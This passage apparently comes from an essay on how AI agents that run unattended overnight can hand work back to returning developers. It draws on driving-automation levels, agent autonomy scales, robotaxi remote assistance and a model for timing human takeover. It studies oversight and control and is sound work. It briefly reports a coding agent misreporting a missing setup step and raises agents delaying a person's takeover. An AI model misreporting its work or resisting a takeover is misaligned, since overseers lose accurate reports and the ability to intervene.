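Software developers have worked out similar lists through practice. The developer behind the blog slhck.info has agents record the original goal, the work done, the important files, the current state, the next steps and any "undocumented gotchas". These gotchas are dead ends, constraints and doubtful assumptions that an agent discovers but that don't appear in the program. The developer considers them the most important part and says the notes help them pick up a project after two or three days away.

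An unattended agent's record also needs the deadline for each question and a way to undo the work. A developer with several records to read has to know which questions can wait, and one who wants to reverse what the agent did has to know whether that is still safe.

The current state should have its own heading, since Li and colleagues' models struggled to work it out from the history. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that stores each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history separately, and shows a small panel at the edge of the screen. A question stays attached to its task until the user returns, and the panel should show when the agent can't establish the current state. The prototype, Orvlet, handles small jobs such as playing music and comparing share prices. Jin and colleagues present the design as a position and have not tested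 it with users, so there is no evidence yet that it makes returning easier, especially after a night of complicated work.

The agent could leave the record below for the developer with the address records. The details are invented, and each entry links to something the developer can check.

| Heading | Agent's entry | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put the street, town and postcode of all 60,000 addresses into separate fields. Keep the old field. | The developer's instructions from 18:00 |
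| Current state | Stopped and safe to leave. The website and label printer still read the old field. | List of running jobs; list of programs that use the addresses |
| Changes | Filled in the new fields for 40,000 records. Left 20,000 single-line addresses unchanged. | Conversion script; list of finished batches |
| Evidence | Compared all 40,000 with the old field and found 12 mismatches. Tested the script on 500 records, all from one country. Did not test label printing from the new fields. | Comparison results; test output |
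| Failed attempts | Split 200 single-line addresses at the last comma, in a separate copy. House numbers landed in the town field in 31 of them. | The copy; log entry |
| Assumptions | Every postcode has five digits. Nobody has confirmed this. | Line of the script that checks postcodes |
| Open question | Split the single-line addresses, copy them unchanged or leave them out? Needs an answer before the label printer switches to the new fields. No harm in waiting until then. | Ten sample addresses |
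| How to undo | Clear the new fields. This loses nothing as long as every program can still use the old one. | Undo script, tested on the copy |

The entry about postcodes may be the most valuable. If the shop has British customers, whose postcodes contain letters, the developer can spot the problem in seconds. Without it, the developer would have to notice one line in the script or come across a British address in their sample.

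The record would save more time in a takeover than in an answer or an approval. By the earlier illustrative times, an answer would still take 3 minutes. An approval might fall from 26 minutes to about 24, because the list of programs saves some searching. The developer would still have to read the script and compare a sample of records. A takeover might fall from 60 minutes to about 39, because the developer would no longer have to search the log for failed attempts or work out which batches are finished. Shorter visits would also make it worthwhile to check on the agent more often.

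The developer could save another ten minutes by skipping the sample and relying on the agent's own comparison. But if the agent used the same postcode rule to convert the records and to compare them, the comparison could miss a wrong postcode.

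## Does the takeover concept survive?

With a good handover record, the developer who returns at 08:30 could take over the address conversion in about 39 minutes. For nearly 14 hours before that, nobody was ready to take over, so by SAE International's definition the agent had no fallback-ready user. Researchers who classify AI agents disagree about whether to keep the idea of takeover, change it or drop it. Driverless taxis already operate largely without it.

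### Keeping the driving levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stay closest to the driving scheme. They describe agents by autonomy, generality, goal complexity, and efficacy, which is how much an agent can change its surroundings. They adapt the SAE levels to describe autonomy. The "principal" is the person or group the agent works for.

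| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 | A single task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Provides input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
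| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without such levels, regulators might apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden the simple ones and leave the powerful ones with too little oversight. Rules for automated cars already vary by level, so lawmakers would have a model to follow.

The adapted scale has no equivalent of the Level 3 driver, who may look away but must respond when asked, and this is a problem for unattended work. At A.2 the principal has to stay engaged, like the driver of a Level 2 car. At A.3 the principal answers questions but doesn't take over. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop when it reaches its limits, but an A.4 agent still relies on its principal when circumstances change or it misbehaves. An agent could therefore rank at A.4 and run all night without the ability to stop safely on its own, which is what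 makes a Level 4 car safe for a sleeping passenger.

A defender could reply that autonomy is only one of the four properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score efficacy from 0 to 5, based on how much the agent can change and in what kind of environment. An agent in a simulated environment, which people can often reset, scores 3 at most, while one that handles physical objects can reach 5. An agent with a low score needs less supervision overnight. The three environments are simulated, physical, and "mediated", where the agent can affect the world only through people. But a shop's live customer database doesn't fit any of them well, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their scoring needs refinement.

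### Choosing a role for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it must consult the user before every step. The paper illustrates this with an agent that is asked five times for the same report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with only the user's role changing.

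| User's role | How the report gets written | Can the user take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | The user is already in charge |
| Collaborator | They divide the plan; the agent reads studies while the user analyses data | Yes, at any time |
| Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further | Perhaps not; the user can pause the agent and request changes |
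| Approver | The agent asks for passwords and for confirmation of the report's format | The role covers only clearing obstacles and approving risky actions |
| Observer | The agent does everything and keeps a log | No; the user has only an emergency off-switch |

The roles distinguish between answering, approving and taking over, which "ready to take control" lumps together. They also suggest that as agents become more autonomous, designers may remove takeover altogether, not just use it less. That fits the evidence that coding agents mostly stop to get answers.

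But these roles mostly describe users who respond. In the example, if the approver declines to provide a key for an analysis tool, the agent finds another method, but if the approver doesn't reply, the agent doesn't know whether to wait.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test has the same gap. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, evaluators would first have the agent work alone, then give it increasing help from a standby user until it succeeds often enough. An agent that passes with quick approvals from a standby user could fail the same tasks overnight. Evaluators could check for this by delaying the standby user's replies by 14 hours.

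A missing takeover button also matters less in software than in a car. Whatever role the product gives developers, they can stop an agent that is working on their own files and edit the files themselves. The button matters more when the half-finished work exists only on the agent company's servers.

One person may also have several roles in the same job. SAE International assigns levels to whichever driving feature is running, so the same car can be at Level 1 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam. Similarly, the developer with the address records could be a consultant until 18:00, have no role overnight, and return as an approver at 08:30.

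### A system with its own fallback

A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over, and Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, wants the same for systems software, such as databases and schedulers, that an AI rewrites as conditions change. One example is a cache, a small, fast store of data that must constantly discard items to make room for others.

Under Tan's scheme, a detector signals when adjusting the cache's settings no longer helps. An AI then writes a new rule for what to discard, and the system tests it, for instance by replaying recorded traffic. The system keeps an older rule that needs no AI and can return to it if the new one does badly. People still decide what the system is for and what counts as correct.

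The argument for this design comes from the car industry. Tan thinks it is harder for a system to detect that it is about to reach its limits than to do the task. Tan says handing control back to a person at Level 3 proved so awkward that Level 4 became the easier target, and therefore recommends a tested fallback over handing work to a person under time pressure. The system then performs no worse than the old rule, whether or not anyone is awake, provided that it can switch back quickly and the new version hasn't corrupted any data.

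Making the system responsible for its fallback can also mean limiting when people may take over. SAE International allows Level 4 cars to delay a passenger's request to switch the system off, and manufacturers may prevent passengers from performing the fallback at all if that reduces the risk of a crash. An agent could likewise finish its current batch of addresses before letting the developer edit the table.

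The main objection is that most agent work has no older version that does the same job. A cache can go back to its previous rule, but a half-written report or a new checkout page can't, so the agent can only make a safe stop. Keeping the old address field would protect the morning's labels, but the agent still wouldn't know how the developer wants the single-line addresses stored. By Tan's own definition, that kind of decision stays with people.

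Tan also relies on the detector, but calls failure detection an under-studied problem. If the detector misses a failure, the system keeps using the bad version. The lesson from cars is also less settled than Tan suggests, because carmakers dropped Level 3 largely due to its cost and rare use.

### Advising a driverless taxi

Driverless taxis can call on people, but mostly for remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle while it does all the driving. Under SAE International's standard, this advice may include a new goal or task, but choosing the passenger's destination is a separate job. A remote driver, unlike a remote assistant, can overrule the automated system.

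In its best-practice document, the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) expects a vehicle that exceeds its design limits to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, though the vehicle can also request advice. UN officials have been working on similar wording. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal describes remote intervention as support for a system that continues to perform the entire driving task.

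Waymo is the best-documented case. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 assistance staff are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars each. If all those cars were on the road, the staff could give each one at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. Waymo told a senator that its staff don't watch the cars for trouble. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the car contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation and can reject their suggestions.

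Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for remote assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. All assistants must have driving licences, and a separate US team deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Robotaxi companies won’t say how often remote operators intervene* that Tesla is the only company that says it allows remote staff to control the car. None of the seven companies that answered the senator's questions disclosed how often their staff step in.

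Agents could use the same arrangement. Answering an agent's question takes far less time than taking over its task, so one person can advise many more agents than they could take over from.

But an adviser helps only if the system asks for help. In AutoVision News's *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman says that frequent calls for assistance aren't a safety problem, but that a vehicle is dangerous when it fails to detect its own confusion and doesn't call. Coding agents appear to have this weakness, since developers correct them much more often than the agents ask for clarification.

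Bad advice is another risk. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says that a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. An agent needs a more selective rule than a taxi, because the user decides what they want but can be wrong about facts. If the developer says that all postcodes have five digits, the agent should point out the ones with letters, but it should keep the old addresses on one line if the developer prefers that.

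Waymo's staff are also at work when a car sends a request. Requesting advice instead of a takeover gives the developer less to do at 18:40, but the developer still has to see the question.

### Someone else on duty

The person who responds doesn't have to be the person who started the job. A driverless taxi's question goes to whichever assistant is free, and software companies similarly rotate who is on call. At 18:40 in Berlin it is still morning in California, so a colleague there could answer the address question during working hours.

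The substitute could also be another agent. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever first asked for its services, which may be a person or an AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent. The chatbot is then the specialist's user. If the specialist needs more information, the chatbot may find it in the conversation without asking the person.

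A substitute can be available all night, which no design for the original user can achieve. But neither a colleague nor a second model that approves an agent's actions can tell what the developer would prefer if the developer never said. Substitutes also start with little context, and in the successor experiments AI models left most of the unfinished tasks unsolved even with a full record.

If the developer is away, a colleague with permission can approve a restart, stop a runaway job or restore a backup, but questions of preference should usually wait. The developer can settle some of these questions in advance by leaving a rule, such as copying unclear addresses unchanged. An agent that stands in for the developer may make the same mistake as the working agent if both run on the same model. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model or limiting the stand-in to reversible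 actions.

### Calculating when to take control

Even a supervisor who is present has to decide when a takeover is worth the trouble. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an optimisation problem. It starts from the idea that an agent's errors cluster because each wrong output becomes part of what the agent reads next. In one recorded session, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place although an earlier search had found it. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step.

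In the model, the agent's incident rate is a constant baseline plus a contribution from each past incident that fades over time. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.5 at first and 0.25 after an hour. An agent that had one incident an hour ago and another just now has a rate of 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.85 an hour. If a person checks the work closely enough to remove 80% of the added risk, the rate falls to 0.25 an hour.

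The supervisor switches between two modes. In one, a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much to check. In the other, the agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor chooses a switching rate, *ν*, instead of an exact moment. At a rate of 2 per hour, a switch takes half an hour on average and has a 39% chance of happening within 15 minutes. The supervisor wants the highest expected value, over a job of length *T*, of:

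g(X_T) + ∫ (f − C − κν²/2) dt − η[X]_T/2 − χN

Here *X* is the quality of the project, *g* is the value of its final quality, and *f* is the value of progress along the way. *C* is the running cost, including the person's time. The term with *κ* discourages constant high switching rates. [X]_T measures how erratically quality moved during the job, and *η* is how much the supervisor dislikes such swings. *χ* is the penalty for each of the *N* handoffs.

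Yan and colleagues trained a policy on simulated projects to choose the switching rate, the amount of checking and the person's own work. The table shows the average value the policy reached, in the model's own units, where higher is better.

| Policy | Agent working alone at the start | Person in charge at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best possible, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
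| Learned switching, with a memory of incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent works alone throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person in charge throughout | – | −96.0 |

With a person in charge at the start, the policy that lacked a detailed memory of incidents did worse than never switching, so poorly timed handoffs can be worse than none. The share of time the person spent in charge depended heavily on how strongly errors led to more errors. When the agent worked alone at the start, that share was 0.9% with the effect at half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength.

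These results come from a simulation in which Yan and colleagues assumed that checking reduces later errors. They did use real records to test whether past errors help predict new ones. In 78 coding sessions containing 52 incidents, and in 950 benchmark runs, a model with a memory of past incidents made better predictions than one without. They call this evidence exploratory, partly because their labels for the coding errors were provisional.

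The model also assumes a supervisor who learns of each incident promptly and can start a takeover at any time. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that late detection would let incidents accumulate and might make steady supervision more valuable, but leave that case for future work. They also leave out emergency stops, because a switching rate can't guarantee an immediate one. For the developer with the address records, the takeover rate is zero until 08:30, so an error at 19:00 could lead to others for more than 13 hours.

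One experiment hints at the effect of an absent user. When Yan and colleagues raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value, the share of time under human control fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the agent alone. Incidents increased and final quality fell. Overnight, human control is effectively unavailable. A version of the model for unattended work would need a third mode, in which the agent stops safely and the work waits. Software could then act on the incident rate without a supervisor, for example by pausing the job after two errors in ten minutes.

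### Testing the four assumptions

Level 3 takeover relies on four assumptions about cars and drivers, and each of them holds for some agent work.

| Assumption | Where it holds | Where it fails | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is present and receptive | Interactive sessions; engineers on call | Overnight jobs; users in long meetings | An agreed time of return, a safe stop until then, and a stand-in for urgent questions |
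| The deadline is short and known | A failed checkout; a fare that expires at midnight | Work on a branch, which can wait; the 07:00 label run, if nobody mentioned it | A deadline for each question, based on what is due to happen while the user is away |
| General skill and a look at the scene are enough | Typing a password; choosing between two designs | Approving a large change; taking over half-finished work | A handover record linked to evidence, and time to read it |
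| One request at a time reaches one person | One developer with one agent | Several agents per user; shared rotas; agents that pass questions to other agents | One ordered list of questions, each with a named person responsible |

An agreed return time can replace the user's presence, and a long record can replace a quick look at the scene, but only when the work can wait. In that case, the developer can return in the morning and spend an hour reading. When a shop's checkout has failed, a return at 08:30 is useless and a long record is little better, so the shop needs someone on duty. Takeover in something like its original sense therefore survives mainly in urgent work, where it also requires the training, permissions and logs that on-call engineers have.

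Robotaxis show that one of the assumptions can hold without the others. Waymo keeps its staff present but shares them among thousands of cars. An agent has nearly the opposite arrangement, with one particular user who knows what they want but isn't there.

Deadlines are probably the hardest assumption to replace, because the agent has to discover them. A Level 3 car can roughly predict where its motorway ends, and its maker designs the automated driving system not to switch on outside its limits. A general-purpose coding agent usually has no such limits beyond its permissions. It can find the 07:00 label run by checking the shop's schedule, but it can't find a deadline the developer promised a customer by phone.

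### Ready by half past eight

An agent's user could count as fallback-ready if they have agreed to return by a stated time, are able and permitted to do the work, and will find an adequate record when they return. The developer with the address records could meet this definition while asleep. Readiness would then depend on the job. Someone returning at 08:30 would be ready to take over work on a branch, but not a conversion that could spoil the 07:00 labels. The agent could also use the agreed time to decide which questions justify a call before the developer goes to bed.

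"Adequate" would need a test, such as giving the record to a colleague who hasn't seen the job and asking them to explain what the agent finished, what remains and how to undo the work. If the colleague needs two hours, the developer probably needs more than a quick look before the first meeting of the day.

This definition would lose parts of the original, including the user's role in safety. A Level 3 driver helps keep the car safe, while the safety of the overnight job comes from the agent's ability to stop. That makes the job closer to Level 4. In one of SAE International's Level 4 examples, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus has a failure and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver later takes it back to its yard. The returning developer resembles that remote driver more than the commuter who must take the wheel in a traffic jam. "Ready to resume" would describe the developer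 better than "fallback-ready".

The definition would also no longer include the driver's ability to notice trouble without a request, as with the burst tyre. The user of an agent running unattended at 03:00 has no such physical cue, so something else has to look for failures the agent misses, such as a separate monitoring program that can pause the job.

Availability is also harder to check. A car can detect blinking eyes and hands on the wheel, but a developer who agrees at 18:00 to be available at 08:30 may not be there, and the software can find out only once that time has passed.

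Using the old name for a looser duty could also mislead people about what they must do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A user who hears "fallback-ready" may think the agent will always call when something is wrong, or that they must watch it all evening.

Responsibility would also become less clear. The developer would rely on a record the agent wrote, and if the record is wrong, the developer could be blamed for a situation they had no fair chance to understand. Koopman raised the same objection about cars that pass control back shortly before a crash. An agreement about readiness should therefore specify who is responsible for errors in the record and when responsibility passes to the returning developer. It also needs a rule for mornings when the developer is ill, such as keeping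 the work stopped and sending the question to a named colleague at 09:00.
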